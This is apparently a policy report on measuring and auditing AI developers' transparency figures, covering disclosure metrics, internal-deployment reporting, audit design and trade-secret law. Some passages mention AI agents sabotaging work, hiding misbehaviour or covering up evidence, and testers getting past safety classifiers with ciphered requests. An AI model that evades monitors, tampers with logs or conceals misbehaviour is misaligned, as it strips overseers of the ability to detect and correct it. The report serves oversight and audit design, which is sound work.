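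Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, reached a much less favourable conclusion. They compared the reports of eight large platforms with a public database to which the platforms must also send a record of each moderation decision. The two sources should agree. For decisions that platforms made on their own initiative under their own rules, they often didn't:

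| Platform | Decisions in the report | Decisions in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 171.8 million | 183.9 million |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 30.0 million | 0.17 million |
| X | 20.9 million | None |
| Snapchat | 19.8 million | 0.69 million |
| LinkedIn | 4.0 million | 0.15 million |

YouTube's report contained about 176 times as many decisions as its records in the database. The comparison does not show which source is right, but without the database nobody outside the companies would have known there was a problem. A complete report is weak evidence that a company keeps good records, since X filled in its report about as well as any platform but had the worst database records of the eight.

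Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but labeled no decisions in the database as fully automated. User counts are also uncertain. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Google attributes possible overcounting to privacy limits on tracking people across devices, although the figures cover signed-in users. If every resident used YouTube and nobody else did, dividing a count of harms by 47 million would understate the rate by 62%.

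The templates also call for *recall*, another name for the detection rate, which is the share of rule-breaking items that an automated system catches. Facebook reported 52% and Instagram 73%. YouTube reported 0.15% for users' content and 99.96% for ads, a gap so large that YouTube may have calculated the two figures differently.

YouTube also reported an accuracy of 98.9%, the share of users' content that its system classified correctly. Both figures can be true. If about 1.1% of items break the rules, a system that misses nearly all of them can still classify about 98.9% of items correctly. An AI developer could claim near-perfect accuracy for a misuse detector that catches almost no misuse, so a regulator should ask for recall, the share of actual misuse that the detector catches.

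Platforms were supposed to give these figures for each of the EU's 24 official languages, but only Facebook and Instagram covered them all. Snapchat said it doesn't generally track the language of content, and it reported by country instead. Companies can't report data they never collected, so a regulator should decide what they must log before it designs the reporting template.

Trujillo and colleagues recommend clearer definitions and automatic checks before publication. Software could reject a report with missing languages, or flag a reported Dutch audience more than twice the size of the population. These checks could not detect an incorrect but plausible recall figure.

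### What AI developers have published

AI developers have no comparable template for usage figures, and they leave much of what their published figures measure unspecified. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites Alphabet's statement that AI generates half of Google's new code. A regulator would need to know whether Google counts lines or whole changes, whether AI-generated code still counts after an engineer rewrites it, and how much of the AI-generated code people review. AI often writes longer code than a person would, so a share measured in lines could rise without AI doing more of the work.

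Anthropic disclosed that its staff became four times as productive on average when they used its Claude Mythos Preview model (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, 2026). The figure means little unless readers know which tasks and staff it covers and how it was measured. For example, if AI makes half of a researcher's work four times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the researcher becomes only 1.6 times as fast overall.

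Other disclosures contain no figures. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as "widely used internally" late in its development, and OpenAI said its researchers used its coding agent, Codex, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex versions. Neither description includes how often a person checked the model's work.

Figures on users' mental health need just as much detail. In an invented example, a developer with 500 million weekly users reports that 0.1% of them, or 500,000 people, show signs of severe distress in a given week. Over a year, the total could be as low as 500,000 if they are the same people every week, or as high as 26 million if they are different people each week. If each user sends 100 messages a week and a distressed user reveals it in only one of them, the developer could make the same data sound far less alarming by reporting it as 0.001% of messages.

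A regulator would also need to know what counted as a sign of distress, how many cases the developer's software missed and how the chatbot responded. Even then, the figure would not show that the chatbot had caused the distress, because people who are already struggling may be more likely to turn to it. To test for that, the regulator would have to compare users with similar people who don't use the chatbot.

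### Use inside the company

Figures on public use miss the period when only the company's staff have a new model. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 2026), OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it, and Anthropic used Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026. Internal models may have access to the company's code and training systems, and some staff use versions without the usual safety filters. There are no customers to notice a problem. State laws require developers to summarise the risks of internal use but let them decide what to measure.

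The first decision is which models to include. Delaney and colleagues would focus on systems riskier than anything the developer has released. Charnock and colleagues would include any model that does sensitive work such as AI research or generating training data, even if the public can use it too. Under the narrower definition, a developer might leave out a released coding model that writes most of the developer's training software. The broader definition produces longer reports, but it is better for measuring how much of a company's research is done by AI.

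Charnock and colleagues list fifteen disclosures about capabilities, use, safety measures and governance. They suggest starting with four that should be useful without burdening companies much:

- which worrying behaviours the developer monitors, and how it plans to respond to them;
- how internal models' capabilities differ from those of public ones;
- which safety measures apply to internal models;
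- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how.

Only the last of these requires a number. The descriptions would help a regulator understand a company's precautions but would not show whether the precautions were working.

The report by Delaney and colleagues comes closer to that. They consider a model's means, motive and opportunity: whether it could cause harm, whether it is inclined to, and whether it could do so undetected. For AI systems that monitor other AI systems, they ask what fraction of known bad behaviour the monitor flags and how often it raises false alarms.

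Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics for tracking how far AI has automated AI research and whether human oversight is keeping up, and discuss how feasible each would be to collect. The table compares nine of the leading measures from the three proposals.

| Metric | What it measures | How a company could game it | Cost to collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | Share of changes to training that an expert checks | Count a quick glance as a review | Low if software already logs reviews |
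| Monitor tests | Share of staged sabotage attempts that monitors catch | Stage only crude attempts | High, because the tests must resemble real work |
| Defects in AI's work | Share of outputs with errors, by level of review | Look less hard for errors | High, because staff must track which parts AI wrote |
| Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to sabotage work or hide misbehaviour | Call them misunderstandings | High, because it needs extensive monitoring |
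| Permission lists | What AI may do without human approval | Grant frequent exceptions | Fairly low |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent on research and on checking AI | Log time as checking when nobody is reading | Moderate, with privacy concerns |
| Staff surveys | How much faster researchers think AI makes them | Survey only enthusiasts | Low |
| Use of computing power | Share that goes to AI working inside the company | Relabel the work | Fairly low |
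| Capital share | Computing costs as a share of research spending | Move costs between categories | Low |

The human review metric is easy to collect and directly relevant to safety, but the result depends heavily on the unit counted. Suppose a company makes 900 small changes of 10 lines each and 100 large ones of 1,000 lines each. If experts review all the small changes and none of the large ones, the company can report that they reviewed 90% of changes, although they read only 8% of the code. A regulator could ask for the share of changes reviewed, broken down by size and by how much damage a mistake could do. It should also define what counts as a review, for example by requiring the reviewer to understand and approve the change.

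Counting defects would help companies judge the quality of those reviews, but the count would include only the defects that were detected. Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI-written changes contain a serious error. Careful reviewers might find 80 of these errors and hurried reviewers only 30, so the reported defect rate would fall from 8% to 3% as oversight got worse. Chan and colleagues propose that companies record what kind of review each output received and whether errors were found before or after the company put it to use. A rise in late discoveries would suggest that reviewers were missing more. Companies could also have a second team recheck a random sample to estimate the share of errors that the first reviewers missed.

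The financial metrics are much easier to collect but harder to interpret. The capital share is

computing costs for research / total research spending × 100

A company that spends $6 billion on computing and $2 billion on everything else has a capital share of 75%. If AI replaced half of the other spending, the share would rise to about 86%. But if the price of computing rose by half, the share would reach 82% without any automation. A larger training run could also raise it. The metric is therefore more useful next to figures on how the company uses its computing power.

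Most of these metrics could also give too little warning. People may remain essential for a few tasks, such as choosing research directions, long after AI has taken over the rest. If AI did 90% of the work almost instantly, the remaining 10% would limit the speed-up to tenfold. At 99%, the limit would be hundredfold. A survey might show the change from 90% to 99% as a modest increase, even though research could go ten times as fast as before. Regulators should therefore ask which tasks still require people, as well as how much of the work AI does.

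A fixed schedule can miss important changes too. Under a quarterly schedule, a company could start using a model internally just after one report and release it six weeks later, before the next report was due. Charnock and colleagues would require a report after any significant change in internal use, or after 90 days if that comes sooner. Delaney and colleagues tie extra reports to the developer's *safety case*, its structured argument that using the model is acceptably safe. If a new capability or a serious incident undermines that argument, the developer would have 14 days to send an update. Both rules rely on the developer to recognise when a change is important enough to report, so a regulator might add triggers that leave less room for judgement, such as the first time a developer lets a model change training code without human approval.

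Charnock and colleagues did not estimate what this would cost, but they expect most of the cost to come at the start, when a company has to inventory its internal models. Later reports could reuse test results and the summaries that state laws already require. That is plausible for permission lists and computing use, but monitoring for sabotage would remain expensive because the monitors have to keep running and somebody has to investigate what they flag.

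All three proposals depend mainly on data that the companies collect themselves. Chan and colleagues warn that a company might understate automation for fear of government intervention, and suggest that outside organisations corroborate the results or run the staff surveys. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) showed, through a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that outsiders can be given access to internal models.

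## How a reported figure can be checked

Outsiders who check a company's figure may be answering any of four questions. Suppose a company reports that its AI made 20,000 prescription decisions in a month with 40 harmful errors, a rate of 0.2%, and concludes that the AI can work without a physician. (The figures are invented.)

1. Did the company compute the number correctly? An auditor can count the records labelled "harmful error" and redo the division.
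2. Are the records complete? If the logging system failed for a week, the figures leave out that week's decisions and any errors among them.
3. Does the metric measure what the company claims? The 40 errors may be only those that a physician could see in the file, while some injured patients went to hospital and never told the company.
4. Does the evidence justify the conclusion? If physicians stopped most of the errors in time, the low rate of harm is partly their work.

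An auditor whom the company hires to answer only the first question can truthfully report finding no problems.

METR (2026) reviewed a chapter of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the danger of AI automating AI research. It found that Anthropic, in a survey of how its staff used its models, had counted a missing answer as a negative one, a mistake that is easy to correct. But METR also thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse for the survey to reveal much about risk, and it concluded that the chapter did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic relied heavily on unpublished evidence, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that the reviewers did not consider whether leaving it out was appropriate.

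The main methods of checking differ in how much access they need:

| Method | What the checker needs | What it tests best |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with outside data | A second record of the same events | Whether the company left events out |
| Testing the public product | An ordinary account | Whether the figure matches what users get |
| Random sampling | The company's records and a second reader | Whether the records are accurate |
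| Internal inspection | Systems, unreleased models and staff | Whether the metric and conclusion hold up |
| Whistleblowers | An employee who is willing to talk | Whether the company hid something |

### Checks that need no cooperation

A second record of the same events can reveal a problem without the company's help. Trujillo and colleagues found the discrepancy in YouTube's moderation figures using only a public database. But outside records cover only what outsiders notice. During San Francisco's power cut in December 2025, city dispatchers called Waymo far less often than its cars stopped. A regulator with only the dispatchers' records could have confirmed that something had gone wrong but could not have checked Waymo's total.

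Anyone can test a product on public sale. In October 2026 the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good put real voters' questions to seven chatbots. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, skip a required step or turn up on the wrong day. Anthropic's Claude did worst, giving wrong or outdated answers to about one in three voting questions.

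Anthropic objected that the testers had run some of their tests through its *API*, the interface that other companies' software uses to send requests to a model, so some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The testers replied that they had compared the API with the website and found similar results. That answers the objection well if the comparison was large enough. If they asked 100 questions through each and the error rate was about a third, the measured difference could be off by 13 percentage points in either direction.

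Meta had made the same objection to an earlier election test. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that a Meta spokesperson called the analysis "meaningless" because the testers had used Llama 2, a model for developers, through an API. The spokesperson said Meta AI, the company's public chatbot, mostly answered the same questions by directing people to election authorities.

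Both companies have a point, since a voter who uses the website may get a better answer. But other businesses build products on the API, and their customers ask about elections too. A regulator should decide in advance which interface counts, or require results for both. Otherwise the company can dismiss a bad result by saying the checker tested the wrong product.

Forum AI, a company that evaluates models, found at least one factual error in nearly 40% of eight models' answers about elections, according to Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026). *Innovating for the Public Good* put clear factual errors at 5.1% across all its questions. The news agency that reported Forum AI's result did not say how many questions the company asked or how it scored the answers, so readers cannot tell why one figure is almost eight times the other. To make such results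 comparable, a regulator would have to specify the questions, the scoring rules, the date, the model version, and whether the chatbot could search the web.

### Sampling the company's records

An auditor with access to the records can check a random sample instead of reading them all. Suppose the auditor draws 300 of the 20,000 prescription decisions at random, a second physician rereads each file, and every label is right. By the 3/n rule, no more than about 1% of all the labels are likely to be wrong. At 20 minutes a file, the check takes 100 hours.

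An audit sample that contains no wrong labels is good evidence that the company keeps its records carefully, but poor evidence for the 0.2% error rate. The company reported 40 harmful errors in 20,000 records. If it had wrongly labelled another 200 harmful errors (1% of the records) as safe, the true rate would be 1.2%, and the auditor's sample would still have about a 5% chance of including none of them. To show that no more than about 20 labels were wrong, the auditor would have to read roughly 2,800 records.

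It takes less work to concentrate on the files where mistakes are likely. The auditor could read every file in which the patient complained or came back within a month, plus a random sample of the rest. The two groups need separate error rates, because the first will have a higher rate of mistakes than the records as a whole.

The regulator or auditor should also choose the sample, and only after the company hands over a numbered list of all its records. A company that knows the selection in advance can tidy those files. Utah lets Doctronic choose the excerpts for its monthly reports, although the state has since begun a third-party check of the company's figures.

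Even a perfect sample from a company's list can't reveal what was left off the list. Financial auditors therefore check entries in the books against receipts, and also pick receipts and look for them in the books. An auditor could similarly take 50 prescriptions that pharmacies had received from the AI and look for each one in the company's records. If all 50 are there, the company has probably left out no more than about 6% of such prescriptions. Most chatbot conversations have no similar outside record.

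### Looking inside the company

Some faults don't show up in the records because they determine what gets recorded. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous requests. It had not noticed the gap earlier, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). If a company uses a classifier to count misuse, an auditor can confirm every counted case without learning about those missed while the classifier wasn't running.

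Inspectors can look for such faults by testing the monitoring itself. METR's *Updates* describe two three-week exercises in 2026 in which researchers attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor AI agents inside the company. They found new vulnerabilities at both. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI also gave British and American government institutes non-public versions of their classifiers, and that the testers got past them with methods such as writing requests in cipher. The companies used the results to strengthen their safeguards, which means that a test result is soon out of date.

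An employee may know about things that no inspector thinks to look for, such as a second set of records or an instruction to relabel incidents before an audit. But a regulator can't schedule tip-offs, and a year without them may mean only that staff were afraid to speak. Legal protection helps if employees can tell whether it covers them. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal law that would protect whistleblowers on matters of "severe risk". Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the proposal never defines the term. An employee who discovered a falsified safety figure would have to guess whether the law covered reporting it.

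### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from pollution control. From 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an auditor they hired and paid themselves. Among other safeguards, an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for inaccurate reports.

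Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the state's pollution regulator. Their two-year trial covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. They chose half of the plants at random and changed four things:

- the plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had picked at random;
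- a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the cost of measuring pollution;
- an independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat some of the readings, with a 20% chance of a visit, usually within a couple of weeks (*back-checks*);
- in the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how well the readings matched the back-checks.

Under the old arrangement, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract less suspicion than very low ones. Under the new arrangement, that share fell by 23 percentage points, to about 6%.

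Some auditors worked under both arrangements at once and reported more truthfully at the plants in the new scheme, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better people joining. Plants outside the scheme paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than it would have cost to take all the readings, so auditors had probably invented some of them.

Plants in the new scheme also cut their pollution, which was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average in a separate survey of all the plants about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest plants made the largest reductions, which fits the regulator's habit of saving its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. Better information helped because the plants expected the regulator to act on it.

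Duflo and colleagues introduced all four changes together, so the trial can't show which mattered most, though they have some weaker evidence that the accuracy payments helped. They also caution that the results may not carry over to other industries. But much AI data meets one condition for back-checks to work, because a second team can measure the same thing by rereading the same conversation logs or prescription files. This kind of check doesn't work for an auditor's judgement that a company has a good safety culture.

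No frontier AI law uses Gujarat's design. Illinois, for instance, will have developers hire their own auditors. A regulator could instead assign private auditors itself, collect their fees from developers, and pay a second team to recheck a fifth of their work.

Facebook's privacy assessments were much closer to Gujarat's old system. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, settled charges that Facebook had deceived users about their privacy. The FTC's order required Facebook to obtain an independent assessment of its privacy programme every two years for twenty years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, which concluded that the company's privacy controls had worked effectively from February 2015 to February 2017.

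During those two years, Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on its users through an outside app. The company later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. The app had collected most of the data before that period, and the assessors may have been right that the controls Facebook described to them were operating. But the FTC needed to know whether those controls protected users, and the assessors' favourable opinion on the company's own description was weak evidence of that.

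In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order. The new terms let the FTC approve or remove the assessor. The assessor must now gather facts, take samples and run tests, and may not rely mainly on what Facebook's managers assert. These changes address two of the weaknesses that the Gujarat trial dealt with, the company's control over its auditor and the lack of independent measurement, but Facebook still pays the assessor.

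### METR's eleven weeks with Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, METR conducted the deepest outside review of a frontier developer to date. It examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI doing AI research. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5.

According to METR's account, quoted at length in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic showed METR test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and training efficiency, staff numbers, surveys, and documents on research that AI had done autonomously. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees, though the interviews excluded particularly sensitive subjects. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information.

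METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate draws on Anthropic's own index of test scores, which had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, while stressing the uncertainty. If that share is right, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the earlier rate.

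Anthropic had previously published a figure of 1.7 alongside its Haiku 5.5 model. METR got 1.9 because it included models that the company had not yet released. The two figures could both be arithmetically correct. A reader who checked the 1.7 against public data could have confirmed it and still underestimated how fast the company was progressing.

Recalculating the index would not fix some of its weaknesses. It covers tasks whose answers are easy to verify, so it may overstate progress on vaguer work. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's summary, adds that METR's team disagreed about the evidence, although most people on the project accepted the estimate of about two.

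Staff gave far higher numbers in informal polls in October, when some estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because one person's speed is different from the whole company's. The two figures are compatible if AI made about 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, since the company as a whole would then move twice as fast.

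METR also examined the public and private versions of the risk report that Anthropic had published in August. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic wrote in the report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This finding is more serious than the gap between 1.7 and 1.9, because it concerns the overall impression readers would have taken from the report.

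Readers can't check most of this themselves. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely and say where they depended on missing evidence. It acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason deserves weight because a faster race is the danger METR was investigating.

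Redactions had mattered less in earlier reviews. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers compared redacted and unredacted drafts and judged the cuts justified on balance. Lucas Sato commented that redactions did not affect METR's conclusions when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5. The 2026 assessment examined the company in much more depth, and the public saw a smaller share of the evidence.

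### What a company's consent can buy

An outside review that a company agrees to can still produce findings the company would not have chosen. METR criticised Anthropic's August report in the same month that Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public. METR relies on donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest.

METR depends on AI developers for access, and they also give it free use of their models. A company that dislikes one review can decline the next. Anthropic decided when to invite METR, which information to withhold and what to delete, and METR had no power to compel anything. A developer with something worse to hide would probably not have invited anyone. After its 2025 review of Anthropic, METR itself cautioned that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game them.

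A company's provision for outside review can also go unused. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can request an external review of the company's risk reports. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the trust had not done so for the August report. METR's reviews of two of the report's chapters came out in October and November.

A regulator could make this kind of access a reporting condition. The company would have to admit a reviewer at set intervals and give the regulator the full report, and could request redactions only in the public version. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena METR's full report, which would require the same disclosure, but only once.

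### What cryptography and secure hardware can prove

Technical tools can reduce how much a regulator has to take on trust. They help most with the first of the four questions, whether the company computed a number correctly from a given set of records.

A *tamper-evident log* makes later changes to records detectable. It relies on a *hash*, a short fingerprint of a piece of data that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. The log works as follows:

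1. When an event occurs, the software writes a record and computes a hash from the record and the previous hash together.
2. The company sends the latest hash to the regulator every day.
3. Months later, an auditor recomputes the hashes from the stored records.

If hᵢ is the hash after record rᵢ, and H is the hash function, then

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

Editing or deleting an old record changes every hash after it, so the final hash no longer matches the one the regulator received. If the company arranges the hashes in a tree instead of a chain, an auditor needs about 20 hashes to confirm that a record belongs to a log of a million.

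The log shows that nobody has changed the records since the company sent the hash, but not that each record was true when the software wrote it or that the software recorded every event. Another problem is that AI agents may have access to the computers that keep the log. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and said that developers should protect monitoring tools as critical to security. An agent should not be able to edit or switch off the log of its actions.

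**Secure hardware** lets a regulator verify which program produced a figure without seeing the data. Some processors have a sealed area that even the computer's owner cannot normally look into.

1. The company and the regulator agree on a program that counts, for example, unauthorised actions, and both keep its hash.
2. The processor loads the program into the sealed area and computes the hash itself.
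3. The program reads the logs and produces a total.
4. The processor signs the total and the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built in.
5. The regulator checks the signature and compares the hash with its own copy.

The signature proves that the agreed program produced this total on a genuine chip. The regulator still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such chips. The company also chooses what data the program receives. If it runs a tenth of its agents on other machines and leaves out their logs, every signature will still be valid.

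*Zero-knowledge proofs* use mathematics in place of a trusted chip. They let one party prove a statement about data without revealing the data. Suppose the prescribing company wants to prove that exactly 40 of its 20,000 records carry the label "harmful error" without showing which ones. It gives each record a value x, which is 1 for a harmful error and 0 otherwise, and picks a secret random number r for each. It then publishes a *commitment* to each record:

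C = gˣ × hʳ

Here g and h are public values in a special kind of arithmetic. The random number hides x, but the company cannot later pretend that it committed to a different x. To prove the total:

1. The company attaches a zero-knowledge proof to each commitment that x is either 0 or 1. Without it, the company could slip in a value of −1 to cancel out a harmful error.
2. The regulator multiplies all 20,000 commitments together. Because exponents add, the result is g raised to the sum of the x values, times h raised to the sum of the r values.
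3. The company reveals the two sums.
4. The regulator computes g⁴⁰ times h raised to the second sum, and checks that the answers match.

The regulator now knows that 40 of the committed labels are harmful errors but has learned nothing about which patients they concern. More general proofs can cover complicated calculations, even the output of an AI model with secret weights, but they usually take far more computing to produce than the calculation itself, and far more than a proof that only counts labels.

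These proofs don't show that a physician chose the right label for a record, or that there were only 20,000 decisions. A company could delete an embarrassing case before it makes the commitments and still produce a valid proof about the rest. To check that the log is complete, the regulator needs someone outside the company who knows that an event took place. One option is to give each user a receipt containing the hash of their conversation. If testers with ordinary accounts hold 300 conversations and later find all 300 in the log, the company has probably omitted no more than about 1% of conversations like those. If only the company's staff use a model, no outsider can do this check, so an inspector would still need to examine the logs.

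### Proposals for auditing, and too few auditors

OpenAI's June 2026 plan for a federal law would require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to evaluate models before release. The center could not block a model, and the developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. Khan objects that the audit would check whether a developer had followed its own framework, but not whether its public report was complete or its redactions were justified. Giving the regulator a confidential, unredacted copy of the report would make it possible to check both.

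Anthropic published a rival plan eight days after OpenAI's. It proposed a testing regime modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block a model that failed or reverse its release. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for outside evaluators to work inside the leading AI companies, and named METR as suitable. OpenAI's Sam Altman supported giving independent evaluators the kind of access employees have.

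Evaluators who work inside a company every day are more likely to notice missing records than an auditor who arrives once a year, but they may also come to see things as the company does. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once deeply involved in a client's interests. Rotating the evaluators would help, but Gujarat limited how long an auditor could serve one plant and still got false reports. A regulator would also need to control who appoints and pays the evaluators.

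Any of these plans would need more qualified people than exist today. Khan writes that the system of certified assessors that OpenAI's plan relies on has not been built yet, and that the methods for measuring loss of control or AI's acceleration of its own development are not settled. Khan suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, government assessors might be faster to set up and more independent than a new private industry.

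For METR's assessment, one team spent eleven weeks on one question at one company. Repeating that twice a year at five companies would take about 110 weeks of a team's time, or more than two teams working all year. METR has raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so money may be less of a constraint than finding people who understand frontier research and don't work for a developer.

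Assessors also have to protect confidential information. In 2026 attackers stole a METR access key for public models, and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either incident, but a developer deciding how much to show an outsider will take such attacks into account.

Regulators could ease the shortage of frontier AI specialists by dividing up the work. Redoing a calculation, or checking a sample of 300 files against their labels, needs careful staff and someone with the relevant professional training, such as a physician. Ordinary audit firms could organise that now. The specialists would then have more time to judge whether a metric captures the danger and whether the company's conclusion follows from it.

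## Disclosing metrics without exposing trade secrets or creating security risks

An auditor can confirm a company's figures without publishing the logs behind them, but the regulator still has to decide how much of the report everyone else may see. A company that objects to publication may have any of four grounds, and each has a different remedy:

| Ground | Invented example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
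| Competitive harm | Error rates by task show a rival which customers to approach | Publish a coarser figure, or publish later |
| Security risk | A report explains how to get past a filter that is still in use | Tell the regulator now and the public after the repair |
| Personal privacy | A report on a small town describes the only patient with a rare illness | Combine small groups or add random noise |
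| Coordination between rivals | Monthly prices, listed by company, help five developers avoid undercutting one another | Publish industry totals after a delay |

Deleting users' names from a report doesn't stop an attacker from using it to get past a filter. Waiting a year to publish protects a product plan but not a patient's diagnosis, which is still just as private.

Coordination among competitors is the least familiar of these dangers. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual firms charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping that buyers would bargain harder. Prices rose by 15–20% within a year, and the economists Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Overgaard concluded that the figures had probably helped the firms stop undercutting one another. Disclosure might also lead AI developers to race. If one developer revealed that it had moved much of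 its computing power to internal research, others might feel they had to follow, as Charnock and colleagues warn. Both concerns apply much more to prices and computing power than to rates of harm, although a developer might relax its precautions after learning that its rivals do worse.

### Trade secrets and confidential business information

US law has two main definitions of a *trade secret*. The broader one, which the Department of Justice quotes in its guide to public records law, includes any compilation of information that a business uses and that gives it a chance to gain an advantage over competitors. A federal appeals court adopted a narrower definition in a 1983 dispute over FDA records. It covers only information that results from innovation or substantial effort and relates directly to how the company makes its product.

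A model's weights and training recipe should meet either definition. An incident rate probably doesn't meet the narrower one, because nobody uses it to build anything. But it may still be *confidential business information*, a wider category that can include sales figures and customer lists. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from federal agencies, and its fourth exemption protects both trade secrets and confidential business information.

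From 1974, courts generally required agencies to release business information that companies had to submit, unless its release would cause substantial competitive harm or make such information harder for the government to obtain in future. That changed because a South Dakota newspaper, the *Argus Leader*, wanted to know how much each shop in the country received in food stamp payments each year. The Department of Agriculture released the names and addresses of more than 321,000 shops but withheld the amounts. A trial judge found the predicted harm speculative, and an appeals court agreed. Annual totals were too general to reveal a shop's profit margins or sales trends, according to Justia's *Argus Leader Media v. Food Marketing Institute* (2018).

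In June 2019 the Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three and abandoned the harm test, ruling that "confidential" has its ordinary meaning of private or secret. According to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, information now qualifies when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The court left open whether that assurance is always necessary.

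The Department of Justice's *Step-by-Step Guide for Determining if Commercial or Financial Information* turns the ruling into three questions for agencies:

1. Does the company customarily keep the information private? If not, it is not confidential.
2. Did the government promise, expressly or by implication, to keep it private? If so, it is confidential.
3. If the government made no promise, did it indicate that it would publish the information? If it did, the company normally cannot expect confidentiality. If it was silent, the information is confidential.

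A regulator that intends to publish a figure should say so in the reporting condition, because saying nothing favours secrecy. According to the Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling*, information stops being confidential when a company submits it if the agency has told companies that it will publish it. Advance notice also weakens a company's claim that publication takes its property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court rejected such a claim for pesticide data that Monsanto submitted after a statute had set out how the government could disclose them. The company had a stronger claim for data it had submitted under an earlier promise of secrecy.

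The first question also gives companies a reason to publish less, because a company that has never published its incident rate can more easily claim it is confidential than one that publishes it every quarter.

Information must also be "commercial" to qualify. In *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ordered the release of reports on the make-up of federal contractors' workforces because the reports did not describe sales, prices or profits. But the court listed records of a product's health and safety experience as an example of commercial information, so safety metrics for AI products would probably qualify too.

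A 2016 amendment to FOIA restored some role for harm. Unless another law forbids disclosure, an agency may now withhold information only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that this interest is the company's commercial or financial position, not secrecy itself. Three justices in *Argus Leader* would similarly have required harm that was genuine but not necessarily substantial, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Supreme Court Invalidates the Requirement to Show Substantial Competitive Harm*.

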